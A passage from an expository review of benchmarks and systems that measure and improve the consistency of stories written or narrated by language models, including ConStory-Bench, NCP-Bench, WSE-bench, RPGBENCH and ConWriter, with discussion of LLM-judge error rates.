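Some of the unaltered stories contained errors. When Ahuja and colleagues showed people the models' supposed false alarms, a majority judged that 8 of 37 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4 of 17 from o3-mini were real errors. In a separate experiment, their best judge reported errors in 31% of one set of human-written stories and 14% of another. A contradiction rate for generated stories therefore means little without the same judge's rate for comparable human writing.

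### Measuring a whole collection

*Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents CHORD, a measure that compares a collection of generated passages with a collection of human-written ones, without judging individual passages.

For each passage, CHORD asks a language model to sum up the text in one word, considering its coherence and the order of its ideas. It never uses the word. It records the activations at the last token, just before the model would answer, and then compares the two collections of activations:

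MMD² = mean k(g, g′) + mean k(r, r′) − 2 · mean k(g, r)

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²)

Here g and g′ are generated passages, r and r′ are human ones, and k is close to 1 when two sets of activations are similar. The constant σ sets how close the activations must be to count as similar. If the generated and human collections are alike, the terms nearly cancel.

To find out what CHORD responds to, Liu and colleagues edited human passages. Some edits made sentences contradict other sentences, while others only paraphrased them. The scores below show how far each measure moved, in units of its normal variation between samples of human text:

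| Measure | Contradictions added | Harmless paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| CHORD | 84.3 | 6.0 |
| LLM judge, same underlying model | 16.2 | 0.3 |
| MAUVE, an earlier comparison of collections | 27.6 | 27.3 |
| How predictable GPT-2 finds the text | 1.1 | 1.4 |

The two older measures can't distinguish a contradiction from a paraphrase. CHORD gives the strongest signal, but it also responds more to paraphrase than the judge does. Its score for contradictions is 14 times its score for paraphrases, compared with more than 50 times for the judge. Sensitivity to paraphrase matters because generated stories differ from human ones in many ways unrelated to consistency.

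CHORD's ranking of eight GPT-2 settings by how much sense their text made also closely matched people's ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.98. But the edited passages were only 100 to 400 words long, and Liu and colleagues note that their tests don't cover long-range planning failures. CHORD could help researchers compare two versions of a model on thousands of short passages. It can't locate individual errors, such as the door opening wrongly in scene eleven, so it can't be used to produce a survival curve.

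### How judge errors add up

A judge that is right 99% of the time on consistent passages would wrongly report a contradiction in 18% of consistent stories over 20 steps (1 − 0.99²⁰), and in 63% over 100 steps. False alarms particularly distort a survival curve because it is based only on the first reported contradiction in each story, so later correct verdicts can't make up for one.

If NCP-Bench's auditor raised false alarms at that rate and missed nothing, GPT-5.2's true survival rate after 20 turns would be about 51% instead of 42%. The human review suggests a much lower rate of roughly one false alarm in 600 turns, based on four disputed results in 100 runs of about 25 turns. So few false alarms would explain little of the failure rate.

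When the judge relies on a ledger, a missed contradiction can also cause errors in later scenes. If the judge overlooks Tom walking through the locked door, the ledger may now list the door as open. The judge would then flag a later scene that correctly describes the door as locked, and so record the first contradiction several scenes too late and for the wrong reason.

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, their majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If all three mistake the same bluff for an error, the majority is no better than one judge. In NCP-Bench, a second check reviews every reported conflict, which removes some false alarms but can't catch a contradiction that the first check missed.

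A game engine avoids part of this problem. If a program like TextWorld holds the state of Mara's house and the model only describes what happens there, the judge only has to decide whether the latest passage describes the door as open, not work out from ten scenes of prose whether it is locked. A mistake about one scene doesn't affect the record used for the next. Delayed questions with one-word answers can be scored without a judge.

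The engine covers only what its author encoded, which might include doors and keys but not promises or grudges. A judge could check those, and the engine can help measure the judge's errors. Researchers could run the judge on stories with a known state, count its false alarms and misses per step, and use those rates to correct the survival curve for stories without an engine. The correction would be least certain for long stories and for contradictions that depend on what a character meant, because judges may make more mistakes in those cases than on simple facts such as whether a door is locked.

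## Do the stories that models write stay consistent?

Published results vary widely. In one benchmark from 2026, most of GPT-5.2's stories broke down within 20 turns. In another, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99 out of 100 for consistency. In both benchmarks, a player affects the story as it unfolds, while in a third, models write whole stories by themselves.

### Stories written in one go

In March 2026, *Lost in Stories* introduced ConStory-Bench, a set of 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Each prompt gives a minimal setup (751 prompts), an opening to continue (432), an outline to expand (422), or a beginning and an ending to connect (395).

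An LLM judge, o4-mini, then looks for 19 kinds of error in five categories. Applied to Mara's story, they might look like this:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Timeline and plot | Mara leaves on a Monday and later remembers leaving that day as a Friday. |
| Characters | Tom has known Mara for years but no longer recognises her. |
| World and setting | The well is beside the house, then on the far side of town. |
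| Facts and details | Mara's green eyes turn brown. |
| Narration and style | The narrator switches from "she" to "I" in the middle of a scene. |

Some of the 19 kinds of error are not strictly contradictions, such as a mystery that the story drops or a sudden change of tone.

Long stories offer more opportunities for error, so the main score is the number of errors per 10,000 words, averaged over a model's stories. These are some of the results:

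| Model | Average length in words | Errors per story | Errors per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6,237 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3,724 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.71 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 1,442 | 0.38 | 3.45 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o made the same number of errors per story, but GPT-5's stories were seven times as long. GPT-4o never wrote a story longer than 3,000 words, although the prompts asked for at least 8,000.

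A second score ranks the models on each prompt by words / (1 + errors). This rewards length more directly, since a 10,000-word story with one error ties with a 5,000-word story with no errors. GPT-5 came first on both scores.

For most models, errors of fact and detail were the most common, followed by errors in the timeline. Most models did worst when the prompt gave only a minimal setup. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 0.67 errors per 10,000 words on those prompts and between 0.39 and 0.50 on the others. GPT-5 instead did worst when it had to connect a given beginning to a given ending.

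### Why the error rates are uncertain

By these figures, GPT-5 made about one error in every eleven stories. The true rate is probably higher, because the judge found only 55% of 1,000 errors that the researchers had planted in other stories. Two professional novelists found fewer than one in five, so readers may not notice most such errors.

The counting rule lowers the figures further. Wan and Chen (2026) report in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* that the benchmark's released code counts each kind of error at most once per story, so a story with five conflicting dates would be counted as having one error.

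Wan and Chen applied the same counting rule with revised instructions for the judge. In stories of nearly 10,000 words that models wrote in one go, they found 5.4 errors per 10,000 words for GPT-5.6 Luna and 6.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When they counted every reported contradiction, the figures rose to 8.0 and 9.3. *MUSE* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also reports results on the test for newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Even a system designed to improve stories still had error rates in the low single digits in that paper.

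A stricter judge is a much more likely explanation for these results than GPT-5.6 Luna being almost 50 times less consistent than GPT-5. ConStory-Bench scores are therefore useful for comparing models within one study, but not for measuring progress from one study to the next.

Within the benchmark's usual range, the number of errors grows roughly in proportion to story length, but a judge that reads a whole novel reports too few. For an early version of their system, Wan and Chen found that the measured error rate fell by about 40% between stories of 20,000 and 50,000 words, and again between 50,000 and 100,000. They now have the judge read the entire story but report only contradictions that surface in roughly the last 10,000 words, so that it searches a passage of similar length each time.

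### Where errors occur

For each contradiction, ConStory-Bench recorded where the story established a fact and where it contradicted it. For contradictions about geography, these two points were on average 31% of the story's length apart, or about 2,800 words in a 9,000-word story. For shifts in the narrator's viewpoint, the average was only 5%.

The researchers conclude that contradictions cluster between 40% and 60% of the way through a story, but their averages are mostly a little earlier. For six of the seven kinds of error they analysed in detail, the contradiction came on average between 34% and 49% of the way through, and the fact it contradicted between 20% and 24%.

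These errors would come later if models simply forgot what they had written. If a contradiction were equally likely to link any two places in a story, the later place would be two-thirds of the way through on average. A model that forgot more as it wrote would make its errors later still. Perhaps stories introduce most of their facts early, when there is more to get wrong. The judge may also overlook errors near the end, as the results for longer stories suggest.

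The researchers also tested whether models are less certain when they make an error. They measured this by the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token:

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

Here p_i is the probability of token i. An entropy of 1 bit corresponds to a choice between two equally likely tokens. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters had an average entropy of 1.07 bits over the whole text and 1.28 bits in the passages with errors, an increase of 19%. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the increase was 12%.

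The researchers suggest that a system could check its work whenever entropy rises. But the difference in entropy is small, about the same as choosing among 2.4 likely tokens instead of 2.1, and it may have little to do with errors. A sentence that gives a date or someone's eye colour has many possible continuations, so its entropy may be high even when the details are right. It would be better to compare sentences that contain errors with correct sentences of the same kind. Since errors are rare, a check based on entropy alone would mostly flag passages that contain none.

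### A player who tries to break the story

In NCP-Bench, Ma and colleagues have a language model narrate 100 interactive stories based on film plots. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays a character by typing free text. It is given only what the narrator has revealed and is instructed to cause as much trouble as possible while staying within the story. In one example, the player, as Tony Stark in *Iron Man*, announces that he is putting on his armour and flying away, though he has not built any yet.

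The films have an average of 17 starting facts, 15 plot steps and 12 plot rules each. Some rules require a condition to hold for part of the story, for example that nobody learns of a secret before a certain point. Others require one event to come before another, or set a goal the story must reach.

A run ends in failure at the first confirmed conflict, which occurs when the narrator contradicts an established fact, breaks a plot rule, or ignores what the player did. The narrator may block the player's action but has to acknowledge it. A run also ends after 100 turns or when the story has reached all its goals.

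After 20 turns, 42% of GPT-5.2's stories were still running without a conflict. (An earlier abstract by Ma and colleagues gave 40%.) The other models did worse. A run can have more than one type of conflict:

| Model | Average turns | Plot completed | Contradicted a fact | Broke a plot rule | Ignored the player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.9 | 9.9% | 40% | 24% | 31% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.8 | 10.6% | 64% | 32% | 11% |
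| Qwen3-235B | 16.8 | 13.2% | 68% | 33% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.9 | 15.4% | 55% | 32% | 23% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 7.9 | 12.1% | 65% | 47% | 12% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.9 | 10.3% | 66% | 54% | 11% |

Only 3.5% of the 600 runs lasted 100 turns without a conflict, and most of those still hadn't satisfied all the plot rules.

### Contradicting a fact in plain sight

In Ma and colleagues' study, the narrator contradicted facts in the ledger even though its prompts included the current ledger and everything it had written so far. This weakens their suggestion that models fail partly because they have to reconstruct the state of the world from the conversation on every turn.

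In a story based on *Alien*, the ledger placed the captain, Dallas, on the bridge. The narrator put him in a doorway and added, "He's not on the bridge. He's here, waiting." The narrator's text evidently reflected the ledger entry, but it never described how Dallas got to the doorway. In another story, a raft was fully inflated in one scene and deflated in a later one, with no explanation. A better memory would not necessarily prevent these failures, because the problem is how the narrator uses a fact.

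The *Alien* example also shows how strict the test is. Many readers would assume that Dallas had walked from the bridge to the doorway.

Some failures seem to occur because the stories are based on existing films. In the story based on *Raiders of the Lost Ark*, the narrator used Indiana Jones's famous line about snakes long before the plot was supposed to reveal his fear of them. The model presumably learned the line from its training data. It would not have a known line like this to draw on for an original story.

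Some of the ignored actions probably result from the instructions, which make it the narrator's highest priority to advance the plot, "not to obey or faithfully execute the player's claims and attempts". A narrator that takes this too far ignores the player, which counts as a failure. In a spy story, for example, the player sent a message, but the narrator wrote that the character had deleted it without sending it.

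### Surviving by standing still

GPT-5.2 lasted twice as long as DeepSeek-V3.2 but completed less of the plot, because DeepSeek advanced it about three times as fast per turn. A narrator can last longer by letting little happen, since each new event adds facts that later text can contradict.

This may also be why GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, outlasted four much newer ones. That result would be very surprising if survival mainly measured how well a model keeps track of a world.

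A human author faced the same choice when narrating *Iron Man*. In one session, the author tried to finish the story and completed all 13 plot steps in 19 turns without a conflict. In another, the author tried to survive and lasted all 100 turns, but completed only five steps. GPT-5.2 lasted 73 turns in this story, completed one step and failed by ignoring the player. This is only one film, but it shows that a person can finish a story that the models could not, and that survival alone is a poor measure of a narrator.

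The difficulty doesn't come only from the hostile player. Ma and colleagues repeated the test for GPT-4o-mini with a cooperative player who follows the story's lead:

| | Hostile player | Cooperative player |
|---|---|---|
| Average turns | 22 | 46 |
| Plot completed | 17% | 22% |
| Contradicted a fact | 60% | 56% |
| Broke a plot rule | 26% | 9% |
| Ignored the player | 13% | 18% |
| Lasted 100 turns without a conflict | 3% | 19% |

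With the cooperative player, the narrator broke far fewer plot rules, presumably because the player wasn't trying to skip ahead. But 81% of the stories still ended in some kind of failure, and none reached all its goals, whereas two did with the hostile player.

### Choosing from a menu

WSE-bench, which Chen and colleagues published in August 2026, gives the player much less freedom. At the end of each scene, the model offers three possible actions. A fixed schedule determines whether the first, second or third is chosen, regardless of what the actions are. The model then writes the next scene, and the process repeats for up to 20 steps. The model has no set plot to follow.

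The benchmark has 42 starting situations, each with five characters. They come from a game set in China in the year 1100, a simulated modern town, and seven plays, including *Hamlet* and *A Doll's House*. Chen and colleagues ran 12 models on every situation with each of 12 versions of the software around the model, producing 6,048 stories. In every version, the model had access to the full text of the story so far.

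Each group of stories gets three separate scores out of 100. Coverage is the average share of the 20 planned scenes that the model actually produced. Only four stories came to a natural end, and almost all the other early stops were technical failures, such as output in the wrong format. Consistency is the average height of the survival curve. Richness measures how much happens:

R = 100 √(Q × B), where Q = log(1 + d) / log(4.5), up to a maximum of 1

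Here d is the number of meaningful new developments per scene. B is the average of three ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, for the variety of events, the development of characters and relationships, and changes in the wider world. A story with one development per scene and middling ratings has Q = 0.46 and B = 0.5, which gives a richness of 48. Developments that contradict earlier facts still count towards richness because they already lower the consistency score.

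Averaged over all versions of the software, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest consistency, at 99.0, and a coverage of 97.6. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest richness, at 68.0, but was less consistent and finished fewer of its scenes. Grok-4.3 had almost the same coverage as GPT-5.6 Sol, but a richness of only 40.8.

### Consistency and richness

To examine the trade-off between consistency and richness, Chen and colleagues compared 144 combinations of model and software. Only 6 were not beaten on both measures by some other combination. Among these, the combinations with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 produced the richest stories, and those with GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced the most consistent ones. Kimi-K2.6 was in between.

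This resembles the difference between DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 in NCP-Bench, probably for the same reason. A story in which Mara and Tom drink tea for 20 scenes creates few facts that could conflict. But dull stories can still be inconsistent. For every combination that used Grok-4.3, some other combination was at least as good on both measures and better on one. The trade-off therefore applies to the best systems available, and a better model could improve on both measures.

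Among five Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, coverage rose by about 19 points each time the size doubled, but consistency and richness went up and down. The larger models were better at producing scenes that the software could accept, but not reliably better at keeping track of the story. However, the smallest models finished so few scenes that their consistency scores are unreliable.

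Chen and colleagues also tested whether familiar plots cause contradictions, as the snakes line in NCP-Bench might suggest. They expected more errors in worlds based on published plays, because a model might drift back towards the original plot. They found no such effect. Average consistency was 83.5 for the plays, 82.1 for the Chinese game and 78.1 for the modern town. But in WSE-bench, borrowing an event from *Hamlet* is an error only if it conflicts with the new story, whereas in NCP-Bench the narrator must not reveal certain parts of the film too early.

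### Contradictions that appear late

For the six strongest models, 56.1% of first contradictions came after step 10, the halfway point. If contradictions were rare and equally likely at every step, about half of the first ones would come after that point, so the result suggests that the risk rises only slightly as the story grows.

The judges found contradictions in about 15% of these models' stories. Contradictions about time were the most common type, at 31%, followed by those about facts about the world, at 19%. In about a third of cases, the judges agreed that the story contradicted itself but disagreed on the type. Contradictions about who people are and how they are related tended to come early and to conflict with the starting facts. Those about the world tended to come later and more often conflicted with something the model itself had written.

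A model writing a story therefore has to stay consistent with the facts it was given and, as the story goes on, also with the facts it has made up, which the prompt doesn't list.

### Numbers that follow rules

All of these tests rely on LLM judges. *RPGBENCH* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this for part of the story by having the model run a game with numbers and explicit rules. For example, a game about Mara and Tom might include a variable for Tom's trust in Mara, starting at 40. An event in which Tom lends her his lamp might require trust of at least 50 and then raise it by 10.

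In each round, the model lists the events, narrates them, offers the player three actions and writes out the new values of the variables. A program checks the numbers. If Tom lends the lamp when trust is 40, the model has broken the event's condition. If he lends it when trust is 50 and the model writes the new trust as 55 instead of 60, it has made an update error. The score is the share of rounds with neither error.

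| Model | Rounds with no errors | Events that broke a condition | Variables updated wrongly | Agreement with character facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 77% | 9% | 3% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 9% | 5% | 90% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55% | 8% | 9% | 97% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 6% | 31% | 99% |

The last column comes from an LLM judge, which compared the story with a list of facts about the main character. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on this measure, and its stories were rated the most interesting. But it did worst on the rounds, almost all of which contained a numerical error. A reader would probably still have thought that it was running the game well.

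Claude also broke the fewest conditions, so it was good at judging which events could happen. Its errors were mostly failures to update the variables afterwards, so the low score doesn't show a general failure to follow the rules.

When GPT-4o played 25 rounds instead of 10, its score fell only from 69% to 67%. The model writes out every variable in each round, so it can read the latest values from its previous output.

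These models date from 2024, and much better ones have replaced them. The method is still useful because the program's results don't depend on a judge's interpretation of the text. Like a game engine, though, the program checks only what its rules cover.

### Why 42% and 99.0 are not comparable

Most of the gap between GPT-5.2's 42% on NCP-Bench and GPT-5.6 Sol's 99.0 on WSE-bench could come from differences between the tests rather than improvement from one generation of models to the next.

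To begin with, the numbers measure different things. The 42% is the height of a survival curve at turn 20, while 99.0 is the average height of a curve over 20 steps. If GPT-5.2's risk of failure h was a constant 4.2% per turn, as its survival rate implies, the average height of its curve is

(1/20) × Σ (1 − h)^t ≈ 0.65, for t from 1 to 20

GPT-5.2 would therefore score about 65 on WSE-bench's scale, or somewhat less if more of the failures came early. Conversely, a curve with an average height of 0.99 can't end below 0.80, and would end at about 0.98 if the risk of failure were constant.

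NCP-Bench also counts more kinds of failure than WSE-bench, whose consistency score covers only contradictions. GPT-5.2 contradicted a fact in only 40% of its runs. If contradictions made up the same share of its early failures, counting them alone would raise its average to about 84.

Then there is the player. With the cooperative player, GPT-4o-mini's rate of factual conflicts per turn fell by more than half. The same reduction for GPT-5.2 would bring its average to about 92:

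| | Score on a 20-step scale |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 in NCP-Bench, survival at turn 20 | 42 |
| Average over the 20 turns | about 65 |
| Counting only factual conflicts | about 84 |
| With a cooperative player | about 92 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in WSE-bench, average over 20 steps | 99 |

The three middle rows are rough estimates, and each relies on the assumptions behind the previous row. They suggest that differences between the tests could explain most of the gap. The remaining difference is still substantial, because an average of 92 corresponds to a risk of about 0.8% per turn, and an average of 99 to about 0.1%.

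Several other differences could explain some of the remainder. Even a cooperative player in NCP-Bench can type anything, while the player in WSE-bench only picks from actions that the model proposed. The narrator in NCP-Bench also has to steer towards the plot of a film. NCP-Bench uses one model as its auditor, while WSE-bench uses the majority verdict of three, some of which might not have flagged Dallas's walk to the doorway.

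Results for other models also suggest that WSE-bench is easier than NCP-Bench. Models averaged 78 to 84 for consistency in its three groups of worlds, even with small Qwen models from 2024 included. GPT-5.2, a far stronger model, would score only about 65 on NCP-Bench by the same measure. Kimi-K2.5 lasted an average of three turns in NCP-Bench, while its successor, Kimi-K2.6, was among the best performers in WSE-bench. Such a large improvement in one minor version seems unlikely.

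### Measuring progress directly

The simplest way to measure how much the models have improved would be to run GPT-5.6 Sol on NCP-Bench with the same films, player, instructions and auditor as GPT-5.2. If 90% of its stories stayed consistent for 20 turns, most of the improvement would be real. If only about half did, the 99.0 would mainly reflect an easier test. With 100 stories, the 42% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so a small improvement would be hard to detect without repeated runs.

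Researchers could also run GPT-5.2 on WSE-bench, where a score of 97 or 98 would mean that the older model was already nearly as consistent as the newer one when nobody was trying to trip it up. Testing both models with both kinds of player would show whether the newer model is better at keeping track of the story or only at resisting false claims. In each case, researchers would need to report how far the plot advanced, because otherwise a model could score well by letting nothing happen.

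None of these benchmarks has results for models released since September 2026. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (October 2026) includes Claude Fable 5, a slightly older model, but tests how well models help design interactive stories rather than how well they narrate them. The newest models could be much more consistent than GPT-5.2 under pressure, but nobody has published the comparison yet.

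## Do added memory, planners and game engines keep stories consistent?

When a model loses track of earlier details, developers often build software around it, which may summarise earlier scenes, plan later ones, check drafts or run a small game engine. In NCP-Bench, narrators contradicted facts listed in their prompts, so giving a model the facts is not always enough. A system also needs some way to respond when the next passage conflicts with them.

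### Who decides what is true

Systems can be grouped by what has the final say over the facts of a story. Suppose Tom tries the cellar door while it is still locked and the only key is in the well:

| Design | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone. Whatever the model writes becomes canon. | The model has to find the sentence about the lock in the story so far. | The sentence is outside the context window, or the model fails to use it. |
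| Notes. The prompt also contains facts or plans, which the model can ignore. | The prompt includes "The cellar door is locked". | The note is missing or out of date, or the model writes that the door opens anyway. |
| A checking ledger. Each draft has to agree with a fact ledger. | The model drafts "The door swung open". A check finds the conflict, and the model rewrites the sentence. | The check misses the conflict, or a wrong entry makes it reject a correct scene. The rewrite may leave Tom on the cellar stairs in the next paragraph. |
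| An engine. A program has to accept each change before the model narrates it. | The model translates Tom's action into "open cellar door". The program refuses, and the model narrates the refusal. | The model picks the wrong command, the program has no rule for crowbars, or the narration says that the door opened anyway. |

Real systems often combine these designs. A planner usually produces notes, because the narrator can depart from the plan.

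Chen and colleagues trace how such systems developed. Re3 (2022) wrote each passage from a prompt that combined an overall plan with the current state of the story. DOME (2025) revised its outline as it wrote, kept a memory of when things happened and checked for conflicts. FactTrack (2025) worked on outlines before any prose existed and recorded the period for which each fact held. In Mara's story, it might record that Mara has the key until the end of scene one and that the key is in the well after that.

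Researchers have mostly tested each of these systems as a whole, so it is hard to tell which part helped. A few recent experiments add or remove one part at a time.

### Notes alongside the full story

WSE-bench is the largest of these experiments. Chen and colleagues kept the starting situations and the schedule of player choices the same, and varied three parts of the software:

- **Character agents.** The narrator decides what the other four characters do, or one extra model call proposes actions for all of them, or each character gets a separate call.
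- **A planner.** Before each scene, another call combines the player's action with the characters' proposals into a plan of up to 12 linked events. The narrator receives the plan in place of the proposals.
- **A memory.** After each scene, another call lists lasting changes to characters, relationships and facts. A program applies them to a structured record, which later calls receive.

The memory and the planner both count as notes. Nothing compared a new scene with the record or forced the narrator to follow the plan. The table shows the average effect of each part on the six strongest models, in points, with 95% intervals for consistency:

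| Part added | Scenes produced | Consistency | Richness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | −14.1 | +0.3 (−1.3 to +2.0) | −2.4 |
| Planner | −5.5 | −5.3 (−7.1 to −3.4) | +3.4 |
| One agent for all other characters | −4.1 | −3.2 (−5.2 to −1.2) | +9.2 |
| A separate agent for each character | −7.5 | −2.7 (−5.2 to −0.4) | +14.6 |

The memory made almost no difference to consistency, and the interval leaves little room for a large average effect. But every version of the software also gave the model the complete story so far. The experiment therefore measured

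Δ = Y(H, M) − Y(H, ∅)

where Y is the score, H the full history and M the structured record. It shows what a record adds for a model that can already read everything. It doesn't show what a record would add in a novel too long for the context window, where the record might be the only trace of the first scene.

The memory also shortened many stories, because the software stopped a story whenever a memory update failed. This happened in about a quarter of the stories that the strongest models wrote with the memory. Across all 12 models, 1,021 failed updates cut off 12,672 later scenes. Much of this loss comes from how the software handled errors, since it could have continued with the old record, although that record would have been out of date.

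The memory lowered consistency by 5.6 points for the six Qwen models, most of them small. The same model did every task, so a model that was bad at telling the story also had to extract its facts. Chen and colleagues suggest that extraction can lose information and adds another step that can fail.

The planner helped mainly by coordinating the characters. It raised the richness of the strongest models' stories by 4.3 to 5.3 points when the other characters had their own agents, but by only 0.4 when the narrator controlled everyone. It is less clear why the planner reduced consistency. Chen and colleagues searched the plans and proposals for earlier traces of each contradiction. In the strongest models' stories, they traced only 2.8% of contradictions mainly to the planner and 5.8% mainly to the character agents. Their search relied on similar wording, so it could have missed a plan that led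 to a contradiction indirectly. The planner may also have reduced consistency by making stories busier, which gave the models more facts to contradict.

### Summaries that lose detail

In NCP-Bench, Ma and colleagues tested a different kind of memory, HiAgent, which organises a model's working memory in levels and compresses earlier events into summaries. They ran GPT-4o-mini with and without HiAgent on the same 100 films, using the same hostile player and auditor.

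A run ends at its first conflict, so a system that avoids one kind of failure has more time to commit another. The table therefore also gives the number of conflicts per 100 turns, calculated from the average length of the runs:

| | Runs, GPT-4o-mini alone | Runs, with HiAgent | Per 100 turns, alone | Per 100 turns, with HiAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicted a fact | 60% | 59% | 2.7 | 2.0 |
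| Broke a plot rule | 26% | 4% | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Ignored the player | 13% | 38% | 0.6 | 1.3 |

HiAgent extended the average run from 22 to 30 turns and almost eliminated violations of plot rules. The share of runs with a factual conflict hardly changed. The number of such conflicts per turn fell by about a quarter, but 100 runs are too few to rule out chance. The narrator also ignored the player more often. Longer runs explain only part of that increase, because the rate per turn more than doubled.

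Ma and colleagues suggest that the summaries replaced the player's specific actions with abstract descriptions. If Tom wedges the cellar door open with a brick, for example, a summary might say only that he "searched the house". The next scene could then have the door slam shut behind him. They did not test this explanation. Alternatively, a memory that keeps the plot rules in view might make the narrator too strict in following its instruction to put the plot before the player's wishes.

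HiAgent also didn't help the narrator finish stories. Runs with HiAgent completed 15.7% of the plot on average, compared with 16.6% without it. None of them reached all the story's goals, while two runs without it did.

### When notes carry the story between scenes

Notes matter more when the model can't reread the whole story. *EvolvingWorld* (Zong, Guo and colleagues, July 2026) describes a system that continues classic novels from a chosen point. One language model plays the characters. Another, called the World Model, plans scenes and maintains a description of society as a whole and of each location, including important objects such as a Christmas tree by a window.

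For each scene, the World Model chooses the characters, the place and the situation, and each character receives a motive. The World Model then picks who acts next, the character model writes the action, and the World Model updates the state. These steps repeat until the scene ends. The character model then updates the profile of every character who took part.

The system chooses which properties to track for each book, so a detective's profile can record habits of investigation and an orphan's can record social position. It also keeps weak evidence separate from the profile. If Tom lies once about having a spare key, the system can note the lie without describing him as dishonest, then change the profile if he keeps lying. When Zong and colleagues removed this separate record, the score for how faithfully profiles reflected events fell from 77.9 to 65.3 out of 100.

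They also switched off the updates themselves. Some of the resulting drops say little, because several scores measure the quality of the updates, and a system that makes none will naturally do badly. Scene continuity is a more independent measure. For this score, an LLM judge reads the whole sequence of scenes and considers direction, transitions, pacing and unfinished storylines:

| | GPT-5.3 Chat | Llama 3.1 8B |
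|---|---|---|
| All updates | 68.4 | 34.2 |
| No world updates | 58.9 | 27.0 |
| No world or character updates | 52.9 | 7.7 |

Both kinds of update therefore seem to help keep a story consistent. The result probably differs from WSE-bench's because switching off the updates in *EvolvingWorld* removes most of the character model's information about earlier scenes. The model receives the current states and the scene in progress, but not the full text of those scenes. In WSE-bench, a model without the structured record still had access to earlier scenes.

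The continuity score doesn't count contradictions, though. A well-paced story with smooth transitions could score highly even if Mara's key moved from the well to her coat without explanation.

The states also contained many errors. The judge starts each score at 50, adds points for merits and subtracts points for faults. GPT-5.3 Chat scored 51 for the accuracy of its description of society and 65 for its descriptions of places. Nothing in the system rejects a wrong update, so a later scene can be consistent with a false record. All the characters share one objective state, so the system can't separately record a character's false belief, such as Tom's belief that the key is in the kitchen.

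### Checking each scene before accepting it

*ConWriter*, published in August 2026, gives its ledger more authority. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConWriter*, treat each scene as a transition that has to pass a check before it can enter the story. No model needs extra training. The system works as follows:

1. It divides the request into scene plans and sets up two memories. One holds things that should not change, such as the premise, the world's rules and the style. The other holds events, the condition of each character and object, relationships, times and unresolved threads.
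2. Before each scene, it retrieves the entries most relevant to that scene.
3. It writes three lists for the scene: Pre, what must be true beforehand; Post, what must be true afterwards; and Forbid, what must not happen. It then checks that the memory supports everything in Pre.
4. The model drafts the scene, guided by these lists and by reminders of mistakes it tends to make.
5. The system counts violations in the draft.
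6. If it finds any, the model rewrites the sentences responsible, and the system checks the scene again. This can happen only a limited number of times.
7. An accepted scene joins the story and updates the memory. If no version passes, the system leaves the scene out and keeps the old memory.

For a scene in which Tom fetches Mara's key, Pre might contain "the key is in the well", Post "Tom has the key", and Forbid "the cellar door opens". The number of violations is

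V = V_Pre + V_Post + V_Forbid + V_Facet

where the last term covers more general problems with the timeline, characters, facts, common sense or style. The system accepts a scene only if V = 0.

It also estimates how uncertain the model was about each sentence, using token probabilities where available and otherwise a rough substitute based on vocabulary and punctuation. High uncertainty leads to more checking but does not count as an error. That caution makes sense, because entropy was only slightly higher than usual in the flawed passages of ConStory-Bench stories.

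Li and colleagues tested the system on 20 prompts from ConStory-Bench, each at three minimum lengths. They used three models: Qwen3.5-Plus, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4 nano. The table shows the average number of errors per 10,000 words:

| Minimum length | Model alone | With DOME | With ConWriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 words | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 6,000 words | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 12,000 words | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.17 |

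ConWriter did better than the models alone at every length, while DOME helped in some settings and made others worse, so planning and memory don't guarantee improvement. ConWriter's results are promising but rest on few errors. At 3,000 words, its score corresponds to two detected errors in 60 stories. Most of the gain at that length came from DeepSeek, which went from about ten errors to one. The judge also looks for the same five categories of error that ConWriter checks, so ConWriter may do less well on other kinds of mistake.

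To find out which parts mattered, Li and colleagues removed one at a time, using DeepSeek and the shortest target length:

| Version | Errors per 10,000 words | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 0.13 | 3,643 |
| No changing memory | 0.75 | 6,738 |
| No structured checks | 0.68 | 7,724 |
| No uncertainty estimate | 0.55 | 7,616 |
| Model alone | 1.07 | 4,517 |

Removing any part of the system made the results worse, but this evidence is weaker than it appears. The complete system made one detected error in its 20 stories, so two or three more would have changed its score considerably. The reduced versions also wrote about twice as much, so they differed from the complete system in length as well as in the missing part. Surprisingly, removing the uncertainty estimate did almost as much damage as removing the memory, even though the estimate only directs extra checking.

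The repair step can also fail. With ConWriter, GPT-5's errors fell from 0.31 to 0.07 in 3,000-word stories, but the model couldn't reliably finish the longer ones. When the checker reported many violations, GPT-5 sometimes left them uncorrected, or corrected them and then missed the required length. Li and colleagues suggest that repeated corrections made it focus on the checker at the expense of its other instructions.

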